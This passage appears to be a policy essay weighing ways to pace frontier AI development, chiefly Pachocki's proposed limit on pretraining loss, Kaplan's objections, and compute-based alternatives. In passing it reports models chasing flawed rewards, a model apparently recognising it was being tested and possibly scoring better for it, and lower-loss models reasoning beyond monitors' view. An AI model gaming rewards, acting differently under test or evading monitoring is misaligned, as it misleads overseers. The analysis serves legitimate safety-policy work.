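There would be little time to carry out the plan. OpenAI's unreleased November model already had a loss of 0.732. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would need about two and a half months from there to reach the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. Companies could agree on a voluntary limit in that time, but judging by the EU's record, a law would probably arrive years late.

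KIberblick also lists weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies measure loss on different data, the loss figure does not show which particular abilities a model has, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The unknown minimum makes it hard to space the limits, because two limits that look equally far apart could represent very different advances. Suppose the minimum is 0.65 and the exponent is the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Lowering the loss from 0.760 to 0.735 would then take 16 times as much effective computation, whereas lowering it from 0.700 to 0.675 would take about 1,700 times as much.

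The lack of a common scale matters less at first. Mowshowitz points out that tracking relative changes in loss within one company's family of models is already useful. Each company could set its own limits, as long as it corrected for any change to its test data or tokenizer.

### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Kaplan agrees that companies need to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but raises three objections to using loss to set the limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This objection rules out a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan summarizes it, would rest on "loss and other measurements".

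Companies could also make their loss look worse on purpose. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training goal, or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. The finished model could be just as good, and customers would not notice because they never use the base model. To get a low score on a capability index, though, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

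That contrast is a little too sharp, because index scores also depend on how much effort goes into the test. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. A company near a limit could choose weaker settings for its internal models, since no customers rely on them. Both measures need an evaluator who can inspect the training run and repeat the test.

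Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A flaw in one training environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Kaplan also compared four Claude models given the same round of training after pretraining. Scores on an automated test of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

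This only weakly supports the objection. Fable 5.2 also showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested more often than the other models did, which could have improved its score. More importantly, the four models have different base models but similar later training. Their scores therefore don't show what happens when companies add much more reinforcement learning to a small model, which is Kaplan's worry.

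Reducing loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has published evidence showing which danger is greater, so a plan that limits only one kind of training would be risky.

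Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds three other measures, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarizes:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index
- tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Embedded evaluators would check the results. Kaplan connects this to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Capability scores are available only after training, so without the wait, a company could learn that a model had passed a limit when it was already helping to build the next model.

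Unlike Pachocki's plan, this one does not yet include a score at which a company should stop or conditions for continuing. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is enough to run existing tests twice at the speed METR tested o3, but a test that takes 18 months to build needs about 13 times as long.

Another option is to limit resources instead of results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much computation companies spend on improving capabilities. Their definition deliberately includes too much, because companies would otherwise relabel their capabilities work as safety or product development. It would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which avoids Kaplan's first objection. But it treats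 activities that need little computation as negligible, including many of the small experiments in which researchers first find out that a combination works.

### Three kinds of advance

How well these measures work depends on where the next advance comes from.

| Measure | Steady combination of known methods | Stored ideas released together | New paradigm from an outside group |
|---|---|---|---|
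| Computation threshold | Weakens as methods improve | Identifies a large run, not its likely gain | Probably never applies |
| Safety buffer | Good if tests are frequent | Fails if the backlog is larger than the buffer | Helps only if the group runs the tests |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Good for pretraining, poor for later training | Good if the ideas improve pretraining | May have no meaning for the new system |
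| Kaplan's combination of measures | Good | Good if a waiting period follows training | Covers only companies that join |
| Limit on computation for capabilities | Slows progress | Slows large runs while small tests continue | Little effect if the method is cheap |

Steady progress from combining old ideas is the easiest kind to manage, because each test gives developers information about the next model. The main danger is that the testing schedule stays fixed while progress speeds up. Scheduling tests by measured capability would avoid this better than scheduling them by date.

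Stored ideas are harder to handle because people can learn little about the next model from the last one released. If the company tested only finished models, a 30-fold rise in effective computation in one run, as in the earlier example of stored methods and chips, would exceed a 20-fold buffer before any test. Requiring a test after every fourfold increase would mean at least two tests during the run. Loss has an advantage here because developers already track it throughout pretraining and could stop partway.

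Evaluators could get earlier notice by asking the company for a list of methods that have passed small trials but have not yet gone into a frontier model, with the gain measured at several model sizes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computation. All three measurements are useful, but none would reveal a backlog of unused methods. Companies could report the estimated total gain from these methods without naming them.

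A new paradigm from outside the leading companies would largely fall outside these agreements. The group that developed it might not have signed them, and its system might not predict text, so there would be no pretraining loss to compare. If Byrnes is right about how little compute it would need, its training would also fall far below any threshold. Anthropic expects paradigm-shifting ideas to arrive years apart, so this is probably the rarest of the three. But limits on the leading companies could make an outsider somewhat more likely to get there first, by giving others time to catch up and a reason to look for methods that the limits don't cover.

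Safety staff can still prepare for an outside advance by building tests that do not depend on how a system works. For instance, a test of whether a system can break into a computer network applies both to a transformer and to something nobody has invented yet. Governments or the leading companies could offer to run such tests privately for small groups, which often cannot afford them, and could pay for independent trials of published methods at several model sizes.
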